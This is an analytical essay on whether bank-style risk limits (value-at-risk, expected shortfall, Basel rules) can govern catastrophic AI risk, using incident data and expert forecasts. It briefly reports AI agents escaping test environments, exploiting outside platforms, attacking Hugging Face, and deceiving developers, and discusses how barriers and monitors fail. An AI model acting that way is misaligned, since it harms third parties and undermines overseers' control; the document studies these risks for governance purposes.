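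Under the Basel Committee's 2015 guidance on governance, a bank needs the approval of its board or the board's risk committee to dismiss its chief risk officer, and it should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The guidance doesn't extend this to ordinary risk staff, and a bank would also fire an analyst who leaked client data. But it gives at least one person who can say no a hearing outside the management chain, whereas the three researchers had to write their letter after losing their jobs.

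Such protection isn't enough. JPMorgan's chief risk officer was senior and formally independent, but still approved the higher limit. An outside evaluator has a different advantage, because the developer can end its contract but not the careers of the evaluator's staff. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing METR and three other outside organisations into the company, under protocols that cover disputes and discussions with OpenAI employees. Those discussions will be more useful if employees believe they can speak frankly to METR and keep their jobs.

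## Formal models of whether catastrophic AI risk can be added up and divided

An AI developer could limit how much each product team may add to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. This would work like a bank's limit only if someone could add up the teams' shares and compare the sum with an overall limit. Researchers have proposed several mathematical measures that might make this possible. They differ mainly in whether they add up money, computing power or the probability of one defined event.

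### What a bank's total needs

Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, explains how a bank can divide a total. He starts from the fact that losses add. If the bond desk loses €5 million and the currency desk loses €3 million, the bank has lost €8 million. In symbols, the bank's loss is

X = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ

A risk measure ρ, such as value-at-risk (VaR), turns this uncertain loss X into one number, ρ(X). To divide ρ(X) among its units, the bank assigns each unit a contribution, and the contributions must add up to exactly ρ(X).

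A bank's total risk can be divided into contributions from each unit that add up to the total if the risk measure doubles whenever every position doubles. A unit's contribution is the rate at which the total grows as the unit grows, multiplied by the unit's size. For the two uncorrelated desks whose VaRs of €30 million and €40 million combined to €50 million, the contributions are €18 million and €32 million.

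A simpler method measures how much the total would fall without each desk. It would fall by €10 million without the bond desk and by €20 million without the currency desk. These figures add up to only €30 million, so €20 million of the risk isn't assigned to either desk. AI developers use this kind of marginal figure when they ask how much risk a new model adds to the world, and even perfect estimates needn't add up to the total.

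The bank also wants to know that it is safe if every unit is within its share. This requires subadditivity, which means that the risk of two things together is never more than the sum of their separate risks:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

VaR sometimes fails this test, especially for rare disasters. Suppose two AI models each have an independent 0.9% chance per year of causing $1 billion of damage. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, because it causes no damage in 99.1% of years. But the chance that at least one causes damage in a given year is about 1.8%, so their combined 99% VaR is $1 billion. *Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) notes the same problem in banking, where two portfolios may need more capital together than separately.

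Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases, avoids this. It equals the average of all the VaRs beyond a chosen level τ:

ES_τ(X) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR_u(X) du, for u from τ to 1

At the 99% level, each model's expected shortfall is $0.9 billion, because the damage occurs in nine-tenths of the worst 1% of years. The expected shortfall for both models together is about $1.01 billion, well below the $1.8 billion sum of their individual shortfalls.

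Expected shortfall is also easy to divide down a hierarchy. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) describes the method for a bank with several business units. Each unit's share is its average loss in the cases where the bank as a whole does worst. The bank can then split that share among types of event in the same way, and the parts add up to the total at every level.

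Finally, capital should cover losses one for one. If a bank sets aside an amount of money m against a loss X, its remaining risk should fall by m:

ρ(X − m) = ρ(X) − m

Cash invariance means that a bank with an expected shortfall of €100 million has €80 million left to cover after it sets aside €20 million.

### Expected harm from one agent

Nagaraj and Lee ask how much of this mathematics applies to AI agents. They work out the three factors (probability, severity and reach) in their formula for expected harm in more detail.

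The probability depends on how many steps the agent takes before someone checks its work. If each step has a probability h of a harmful action and there are T steps, then

probability of harm = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that nobody repairs. The repaired share is the chance of detecting the damage in time, multiplied by the chance of fixing it once detected. Reach is the number of records, accounts or dollars that an action can affect. It may grow during an attack, because an intruder can use permissions that the agent normally leaves unused.

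An attack can therefore make all three factors worse at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 12-step sessions of a customer service agent and had attackers interfere with 3% of the sessions. In a normal session, each step had a 0.4% chance of causing a financial loss, or about 4.7% over the session. During an attack, the chance per step rose to 18%, or about 91% over the session. The repairable share fell from 85% to 25%, and reach grew by a factor of 2.5.

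Multiplying the average values of the three factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session. The true average was $1,775, because the three factors tended to be high at the same time. The error is worse for rare losses. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, and attacks made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

Nagaraj and Lee chose all these parameters for illustration and regard estimating real ones as the central unsolved problem. The simulation shows that the error can be large, but not how large it is for any actual product.

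### Why capital has no counterpart

The dollar figures cover only one part of the harm. Nagaraj and Lee represent harm as a vector, a list of quantities in separate units. Their example lists financial loss, exposure of private data, and breaches of regulations. They argue that an AI company has no equivalent of capital to hold against such a list, for three reasons.

The harms have no common unit, and there is no agreed rate for converting a leaked customer record into dollars or into a fraction of a compliance breach. Nagaraj and Lee object that choosing a rate would hide a value judgement inside a constant. However, governments already make such judgements when they put a dollar value on preventing a road death. A developer's board could also choose rates and publish them, so the obstacle is a lack of agreement rather than a mathematical impossibility.

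The defences also can't substitute for one another. A euro of capital covers a loss from any desk, but spare human reviewers can't recover leaked data. Even for a single defence, the harm removed per unit isn't fixed, as cash invariance would require it to be. In the simulation, adding review lowered the 99% VaR by $4,056 per unit at first, but by only $589 per unit once there was already a lot of review.

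The last reason is irreversibility. A bank can replace lost money from its reserves, but no reserve can make leaked data private again. The argument is much stronger for deaths than for one of Nagaraj and Lee's main examples, an irrevocable payment to the wrong account. The company can't undo the payment, but it can cover the loss if it has enough capital.

Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single measure of risk with the set of all combinations of defences that keep each kind of harm within its own limit and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe below a fixed maximum. When they tried different amounts of review and rollback (the ability to undo the agent's actions), 53% of the combinations met these limits, falling to 38% against an attacker 1.5 times as strong.

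A company could still delegate some authority under this scheme. The finance department could be responsible for the limit on financial loss, and the head of security for the limit on data exposure. But they couldn't transfer unused portions of their limits to each other unless a more senior committee decided how much financial loss was equivalent to a given amount of data exposure.

### Many agents on one model

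Nagaraj and Lee tested whether a company spreads its risk by running many agents, as a bank does by running many desks. They calculated how much capital each agent would need to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level.

| Agents | Capital needed per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 agents with independent failures | $153 |
| 256 agents sharing one model | $782 |

Sharing a model makes the requirement about five times as high as it would be if the agents failed independently. The agents in the last row have some faults of their own, which partly average out, but a fault in the shared model can affect all of them at once.

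More agents don't help with that shared fault. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of occurring and costs $100,000 per agent. The worst 1% of cases then includes every case in which it occurs, so the expected shortfall per agent is

$100,000 × 0.005 ÷ 0.01 = $50,000

for ten agents or ten million. This leaves out the agents' independent losses, which average out in a large group.

A company can still add up its risk when its agents share faults. Tasche explains that if all losses rise and fall together, the expected shortfall of the whole equals the sum of the separate expected shortfalls. The addition is simpler than for a bank's desks because there is no reduction for diversification. It is harder to learn how much of the risk the agents share.

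### When is prevention necessary?

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that some limits are impossible to meet with review and rollback alone. They divide an agent's financial losses into recoverable and irreversible losses, and call the irreversible ones catastrophic. They assume that review and rollback reduce only the recoverable losses, so the company can reduce catastrophic losses only by preventing them, such as by denying the agent permission to make irrevocable payments.

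Suppose each catastrophic action costs at least θ and has a probability p. The proof then goes as follows:

1. With unlimited review and rollback, the recoverable losses shrink to nothing, but the catastrophic losses remain.
2. The remaining loss is at least θ whenever a catastrophic action occurs. Its expected shortfall is therefore at least θ multiplied by the share of the worst cases in which one occurs.
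3. If p is smaller than 1 − τ, all the catastrophic actions fall within the worst cases, and that share is p/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is 1.

This gives a minimum that no amount of review or rollback can reduce:

expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p/(1 − τ))

In the illustrative case, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and τ is 99%, so the minimum is roughly $30,000, well above the company's limit of $2,500. The simulated figure was even higher, at about $148,000, because a typical catastrophic action cost more than $50,000. The company must therefore use prevention or accept a much higher limit, and it can work out that it faces this choice before it builds any defences.

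The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that review can't stop a catastrophic action. In Nagaraj and Lee's own first simulation, however, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, including catastrophic ones, and enough review brings the chance of an unblocked catastrophe below the company's maximum of 1 in 1,000. Rollback doesn't affect that chance.

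Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops a catastrophic action with probability q, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − q. To bring $148,000 down to $2,500, review would have to stop about 98.3% of catastrophic actions, assuming it is equally good at stopping large and small ones. That is a demanding standard, but a company can test whether its reviewers meet it. Much also depends on how review and prevention are defined, since requiring a person to approve every large payment before the agent can send it could reasonably be called either.

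In the first simulation, enough review and rollback brought the 99% VaR below $2,500, but the expected shortfall never fell below that amount. A company that used VaR would have approved a design with an unacceptable level of rare, severe losses.

### Computing power as a unit

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a single number for the damage that a misaligned model could do. He designed it for models that developers use inside their own companies. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is

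ECAR = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the number of operations used in training. Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed systems.

In Mehta's worked example, about 400 researchers at a company use a hypothetical Model X as an agent. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It scores 0.70 for autonomy, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code by itself. It scores 0.15 for reach, because it can write to a software pipeline that other systems rely on. Its ECAR is therefore

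3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The company has disclosed only some of the model's access to tools, so the scores are uncertain. The autonomy score could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, and the reach score from 0.10 to 0.25. Mehta uses the upper ends, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put Model X in the strictest tier, above 5 × 10²⁵. Using the upper ends gives companies a good reason to disclose more.

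Mehta adds two measures of how much people know about the model. One counts hours of adversarial testing, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. Model X's 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588 after weighting, below the minimum of 1,000 for its tier. The other measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The company must therefore isolate the model's network, suspend its access to the pipeline, stop adding users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation. Mehta chose these thresholds for illustration.

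The measure is part of a larger plan in which Mehta translates six features of Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis.

| In banking | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and independent audits for riskier deployments |
| Stricter rules for banks whose failure would threaten the system | Stricter rules for the most important AI companies |
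| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities advance quickly |
| Public reports on risk | Public reports on computing power, safety tests and incidents |
| Plans for winding up a failing bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical experts at the central bank | Machine learning experts at the regulator |

Most of these don't require a precise measure of risk. For example, a company can plan how to shut down a model without knowing its ECAR. The proposal is weaker on the counterpart of capital, which does depend on the measure.

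ECAR values are easy to add, and Mehta proposes tracking their total across leading companies to see how fast the industry is advancing. But he doesn't show that twice the ECAR means twice the expected harm. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations on biology could be far more dangerous than one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on customer service, even if both had the same autonomy and reach. ECAR varies almost fourfold across the ranges Mehta gives for Model X, not counting uncertainty about whether he has chosen the right formula.

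The relative scores cause another problem. If a competitor doubled the reach of the industry's most widely deployed model, Model X's reach score would fall from 0.15 to about 0.075 and its ECAR would halve, although Model X would be just as dangerous as before. Fixed scales for autonomy and reach would avoid this.

Mehta expects companies to try to game the measures, as banks have done. Basel responded by stopping banks' internal models from reducing risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta similarly wants companies to use standard tables for the autonomy and reach scores, publish both their own figure and the standard one, and undergo outside audits.

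He also recognises that the banking analogy has limits. Capability doesn't appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check. No market continually reprices an AI company's risk, and AI advances over weeks or months rather than the years of a credit cycle. If the safeguards fail, no equivalent of a central bank can rescue the system with emergency loans.

Mehta considers the objection that his figures could therefore give false assurance, because they look rigorous but lack the conditions that would make them meaningful. He replies that he is borrowing the function of bank rules rather than their form, and that pilot exercises should test and correct the measures. This is a good argument for collecting the data, but it would be a poor one for letting a company release a model because its ECAR was slightly below an untested threshold.

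### Expected harm does add up

Economists would more naturally add up expected harm, the average damage per year. Expected harms measured in the same unit can be added whether or not the dangers are likely to occur together. If one danger has an expected harm of $50 million and another of $30 million, the total is $80 million.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use it to compare companies' thresholds for misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, then add up the differences. For example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one type of attack, causing $500,000 of harm each time they succeed. If AI raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, the added harm is

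10,000 × (0.03 − 0.02) × $500,000 = $50 million a year

Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how a developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less than 1, and open weights may count as more than 1. This adjustment is useful for access tiers because it expresses a decision about who may use a model as a change in expected harm.

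The numbers needed to add up catastrophic risk are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their attack volumes, success rates and release adjustments as illustrative. Even the present cost of cybercrime is uncertain. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any figure. A developer could add up its expected harm from several kinds of cyberattack, but the total would still leave out biological weapons, one of the most important terms.

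Frequent small losses and rare enormous ones can also have the same expected harm. An expected loss of $50 million a year could mean $50 million of fraud every year, or a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of $1 trillion of damage.

A company must also choose the parts carefully. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as expected harm and divide it among a system's datasets, hardware and models, with a risk budget for each. But suppose a model is dangerous only because a powerful algorithm learned from dangerous data. Removing either would remove all the risk, so each seems responsible for 100% of it. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the parts interact and call their division an operational approximation. The division may help engineers look for a problem's source, but a manager can't assume that halving the dataset's share would leave the model's share unchanged.

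### A budget of 1 in 10,000

A developer can avoid many of these problems by adding up the probability of a single defined event. It could define the event using California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Either kind of harm is enough to meet the threshold, so the developer does not need to convert lives into dollars.

The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

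P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

Adding the chances of two events double-counts any cases in which both occur, so the sum can be higher than the chance that at least one occurs but never lower. This is true whether the events are independent, closely related or identical, so a developer doesn't need the correlations that a bank estimates for its desks.

Suppose a developer's board will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of such a catastrophe, or 100 in a million. The board could divide the 100 in a million as follows.

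| Amount to divide | Shares, in chances per million per year |
|---|---|
| 100 for the whole company | 40 for biological weapons, 30 for cyberattacks, 20 for loss of control, 10 in reserve |
| 30 for cyberattacks | 20 for the flagship model, 10 for a cheaper model |
| 20 for cyberattacks with the flagship | 8 for public users, 7 for vetted security firms, 5 for the company's own staff |

This has the main features of a limit hierarchy. If the true chances stay within the shares, the total stays within the board's limit. The biology team can also give 5 of its 40 to the cybersecurity team, and the company will still be within its 100 without recalculating the total, as a bank must after a transfer between desks.

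The budget can also cover risk over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a permanent loss of human control over AI using a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. If the monthly rates add up to H, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A rate of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance that year is about 11%. For a budget as small as 1 in 10,000, H is almost equal to the actual chance, so a developer could simply add up the months. A model that added a risk of 20 in a million each month would use up the whole company's yearly budget in five months.

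An additive measure of catastrophic risk therefore exists. Its serious drawback is that it counts an accident that injures 51 people the same as a pandemic that kills 50 million. The board could add a second, much smaller budget for the worst events, such as a probability of 1 in a million for anything that kills more than a million people. The developer would also need to estimate the probabilities from incident records, expert forecasts or a better source. But even with reasonable estimates, shares of the risk budget might not behave like those at a bank.

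### Where the division breaks down

The shares for different access tiers aren't separate if all the tiers use the same model weights. Suppose the flagship has a flaw with a 5 in a million chance of causing catastrophes among public users, security firms and staff all at once. The developer counts 5 against each tier, or 15 in total, although the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 5 in a million. Closing one tier frees 5 on paper without making a catastrophe any less likely. If the developer gives those 5 to an unrelated project that uses them in full, the real chance rises from 5 to 10 in a million, while the total on paper stays at 15. The developer is still within its budget, but managers who rely on the total will misjudge how their decisions affect the risk.

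Shared weights also make it easy for every team to make the same mistake. Each might assume that the model's safeguards basically work. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have a hole that nobody has noticed, and the hole would create a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe, this adds

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

which is the company's entire budget. A bank's desks can share a mistaken model too, but their daily results are likely to expose it sooner.

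Attackers create a different problem because they can respond to the limits. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that the defender monitors and one where the attacker can't be detected. Better monitoring makes the attacker put more effort into the other route. Suppose two access tiers each use 10 in a million, and four times the effort doubles an attacker's results. If the developer then halves the results that any given effort produces in the public tier, their model gives

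- 3.2 in a million for the public tier, down from 10
- 12.6 in a million for the other tier, up from 10

The total falls from 20 to 15.8, so the new monitoring is worth having. But the team in charge of the other tier now exceeds its limit of 10 without having changed anything. The increase in that tier is smaller if some attackers give up instead of switching. A bank would see such an excess within a day, but the AI developer may not notice until an attacker succeeds.

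The same model suggests that a developer can use up the budget by selling more agents. A flaw in an AI model becomes more valuable to attackers as more agents depend on that model, so attackers may search harder for flaws. The probability for each agent would then rise with sales, and a share of the budget based on last year's sales would be too low.

Other developers' models are the hardest to include. If ten developers each keep their risk of causing a catastrophe within 1 in 10,000, the chance of a catastrophe from any of them could be as high as 1 in 1,000. One company's risk can also depend on another's releases. Suppose attackers must break into a power company's network and then damage its equipment. One developer's model helps them break in, but only 1% of those who get in can do the damage. If a competitor releases a model that raises this to 10%, the first developer's contribution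 to successful attacks rises tenfold, even though its own model hasn't changed.

Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all acknowledged some dependence on what other developers do. A regulator could set a risk budget for the whole industry and give each company a share. It would then have to decide whose share an attack counts against when the attacker used three companies' models. Counting the full probability against all three would be safe, because it could only overstate the total risk. Splitting the probability equally would be more accurate, but each company would then appear less risky whenever attackers also used a competitor's model.

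## What incident records and expert forecasts offer in place of a loss history

A developer that wants to divide a yearly catastrophe risk budget of 1 in 10,000 among its teams has to know how likely a catastrophe is. Banks get their probabilities from past losses, but AI developers have had no catastrophe to learn from, so they would have to use smaller accidents and expert judgement.

### The hardest case inside banking

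Banks use past losses both to set trading limits and to check them. Under the Basel Committee's rules, if a desk's daily losses exceed its 99% value-at-risk (VaR) more than 12 times in a year, when two or three times is normal, the bank can no longer use its own model to calculate the desk's capital requirement.

Operational risk gives banks much less to check against. A bank may record thousands of botched payments and wait decades for a rogue trader. The Basel rules of 2004 nevertheless let large banks calculate capital for such losses with their own models, and many chose the loss distribution approach. It works like this:

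1. Estimate from past records how many losses occur in a year (the frequency).
2. Estimate how large a single loss tends to be (the severity).
3. Simulate a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each, and adding them up.
4. Repeat this a million times and find the total that only 1,000 of the simulated years exceed.

The bank then holds enough capital to cover that total. Under this 99.9% one-year standard, operational losses should exceed the capital only one year in a thousand.

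The rules asked for just five years of the bank's own data. Suppose a bank has ten losses above €1 million each year, which gives it 50 to work with, and that the chance of a loss larger than x million is x⁻ᵃ, a common shape for data with occasional giants. One enormous loss then accounts for most of the damage in the worst years. With ten losses a year, the one-in-a-thousand year is roughly the year with a one-in-10,000 loss:

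a = 1.5: 10,000^(1/1.5) ≈ €460 million

a = 1.2: 10,000^(1/1.2) ≈ €2,150 million

Fifty losses are too few to distinguish reliably between a tail exponent of 1.5 and one of 1.2, so a bank could use the same records to justify half a billion euros of capital or more than two billion. Banks added other banks' losses and their own staff's guesses about events that had never happened. This helped a little but gave the banks more discretion.

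In its 2017 reforms, the Basel Committee stopped letting banks use these models. Some banks had held too little capital for their losses around the financial crisis, many of which came from misconduct that the models handled badly. The Committee had also complained that the models were complex and that banks built them too differently for the results to be compared. It replaced them with a formula based mainly on a bank's income. The formula can also include the bank's average losses over ten years, but the European Union left those out. A European bank with a long record of fraud therefore holds the same capital under the formula as an equally large bank with a clean record.

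This is discouraging for AI developers, who have far less data than the banks did. Under the Committee's rules, larger banks must still collect loss records, which managers use to find weak controls. But the Committee stopped trusting extrapolation from ordinary losses to the worst year in a thousand, and a catastrophe budget for AI would require extrapolating even further.

### Three years without a catastrophe

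Take a developer that has run powerful models for three years without a catastrophe. If the chance was p each year and the years were independent, such a record had a probability of (1 − p)³. The highest p that still gives the record a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

At 95% confidence, three clean years rule out only annual probabilities above about 63%. That figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and nobody thinks the risk is that high. A belief that the risk is 1%, or 0.001%, must therefore rest on evidence other than the record.

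| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual probability not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Developers could pool their experience, as banks do when they exchange loss data. Five companies with three clean years each would have 15 in total, which would lower the bound to 18%. But the companies borrow each other's methods, so their years aren't fully independent and the true bound is higher.

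The calculation also assumes that p stayed constant, but it almost certainly changed. Anterola and colleagues list how often successive models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed in all ten attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, from April, succeeded in six of ten. Years in which no model could carry out such an attack are very poor evidence about the risk from models that can.

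A developer that counts only its newest model may have three months of experience. Even if catastrophes happened at an average rate of one a month, there would be about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing none in three months, so three months without a catastrophe is barely enough to rule out a rate that high.

Tests in which a model never succeeds call for the same caution. Anterola and colleagues inferred from Opus 4.6's ten failures that its success rate was below 5%. But a model that succeeded a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about 6% of cases, so at 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above roughly 26%.

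### Incident databases and reporting duties

Smaller accidents are common enough to count. The AI Incident Database relies largely on reports that people submit. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news coverage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the OECD's records up to August 2026 and concludes that misuse and crime already do substantial harm and that the number of incidents is still rising rapidly.

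Such counts are hard to turn into a probability. More incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, or just that more people use it and more journalists write about it. Nobody publishes the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that voluntary databases collect the events that attract the most attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds many documented cases of scams and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

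Ordinary cybercrime gives some idea of how incomplete a record of losses can be. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of its worldwide cost that is about 30 times the losses reported to the FBI. Part of the gap exists because most reports to the FBI come from Americans and the larger figure includes spending on defence. Even so, a developer that set a limit from reported losses alone could make it far too loose.

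Governments have begun to require reports. Under California's law, SB 53, developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Developers and members of the public can report confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. (Cal OES is the state's emergency services office.)

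California's AI safety law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A catastrophe also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state said the attack didn't meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This threshold serves risk analysts poorly, because the state will get reports of disasters that would have become public anyway, while companies need not report many of the accidents analysts could learn the most from.

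Outside analysts won't see the individual reports either. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records laws and that the state will instead publish an annual summary without names, the first due in 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, but a yearly summary without details is of little use for estimating how one kind of failure leads to another.

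California may expand its incident reporting. In November 2026, the Governor's statement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended this after dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms. *Trust but Verify* also recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

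European rules are already broader. Developers that follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach can count even if nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have come closer to being reportable there. Britain has no mandatory reporting. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the country's approach, along with the lack of any official definition of acceptable risk.

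### From near misses to disasters

An agent that escapes its test environment and does little damage before staff stop it is a near miss. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, lists incidents in 2026 at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Near misses would be the best substitute for a loss history if someone knew how often they turn into something worse:

catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that one becomes a catastrophe

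If there are 24 escapes a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected rate is 0.024 catastrophes a year, or about one every 42 years. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the rate is about one every 4,200 years. The number of escapes is easier to estimate than the chance that one causes a catastrophe.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can learn something about meltdowns from many events that came nowhere near one. When a pump fails at an American reactor, for example, the Commission uses a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safety systems would also fail and the core would be damaged. If that probability is at least 1 in a million, it records the event as a precursor.

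To copy this, an AI developer would need to know which barriers still stood between each escape and a catastrophe. It would also need to know how often each barrier fails, which it could measure by having testers attack it, and it would need a consistent way of finding escapes. OpenAI extended its monitoring in August 2026, so a later rise in the number of escapes it detects could mean that detection has improved.

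The barriers must also fail for different reasons. AI may differ most from a reactor here, because a reactor's parts don't search for ways around its safeguards. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But a model that can get past the first barrier may well be able to get past the second. If the second fails half the time when the first has failed, both fail once in 200 attempts, which is 50 times as often.

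Escapes are also evidence about only one route to catastrophe, and they are weak evidence about whether a terrorist will get help with a pathogen. The closest thing to a near miss for that risk is a user whom the developer catches asking for such help, but the danger comes from users who go undetected.

### What experts expect

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on other questions. It asked them to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change under certain conditions.

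| Condition | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

A limit needs information like this, with a defined event, a probability, and an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the risk. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is 120 times an entire budget of 1 in 10,000, which suggests that the budget may be unrealistically strict or the present situation alarming.

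Events will rarely show whether the experts were right. If the true annual risk is 1.5%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 14%; if it is 0.3%, the chance is 3%. Ten years without one would therefore not rule out either figure. Another of the experts' predictions was easier to check. Most thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests during the study indicated that a model released in April 2025 had already done so. The experts may still have judged the risk of epidemics well, but this error is some reason for doubt.

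A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), questioned 272 experts in three rounds late in 2025. Participants saw each other's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. On average they gave a 21% chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, and a 12% chance if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year.

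The published range around the 21% estimate is 15% to 27.5%. This range measures how much the panel's average might shift with a different sample of experts, not how far the average might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They also cite tournaments in which forecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although those tournaments set the threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths rather than one million.

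The definition of catastrophic harm may have strongly affected the experts' answers. It covered harm that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Cybercrime perhaps already costs $500 billion a year, so an expert who counted accumulated losses could reach $100 billion without imagining any single disaster. Another might have pictured a pandemic. A board couldn't safely use the average of their answers as the probability of either kind of harm.

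The experts' answers also can't be added up to get an overall chance of catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe occurring.

### Modelling a cyberattack step by step

Experts may do better with smaller questions than with one overall probability. For example, they could be asked how many criminal groups attempt a certain attack, or how often those groups get past a victim's defences. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement in its risk estimates.

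SaferAI built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks on this principle. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe six steps. They chose representative attacks, broke each one into its parts, and estimated the yearly damage without AI. They then picked two hacking tests as indicators of what AI can do, asked how each level of performance would change the parts, and simulated the total many times. The parts multiply:

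yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Human experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 best guesses, with a plausible range and a confidence level for each, then discuss them with the others and make the estimates again.

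The experts agreed fairly well about probabilities and much less about quantities such as the number of attackers. Some adjusted their stated uncertainty when they disagreed with the group, and others hardly did. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it.

For the other eight attacks, SaferAI used a language model to simulate five experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers. On the ransomware attack, where the two methods could be compared, human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the model did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The model also predicted that current AI would reduce the damage from two kinds of attack, partly because its estimates had narrowed the uncertainty in the baseline. Most of the project's results therefore come from the model, which seems to underestimate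 risk.

Gaps this large are unsurprising because the result is the product of four parts. If one expert's estimate is twice another's on each part, their results differ by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

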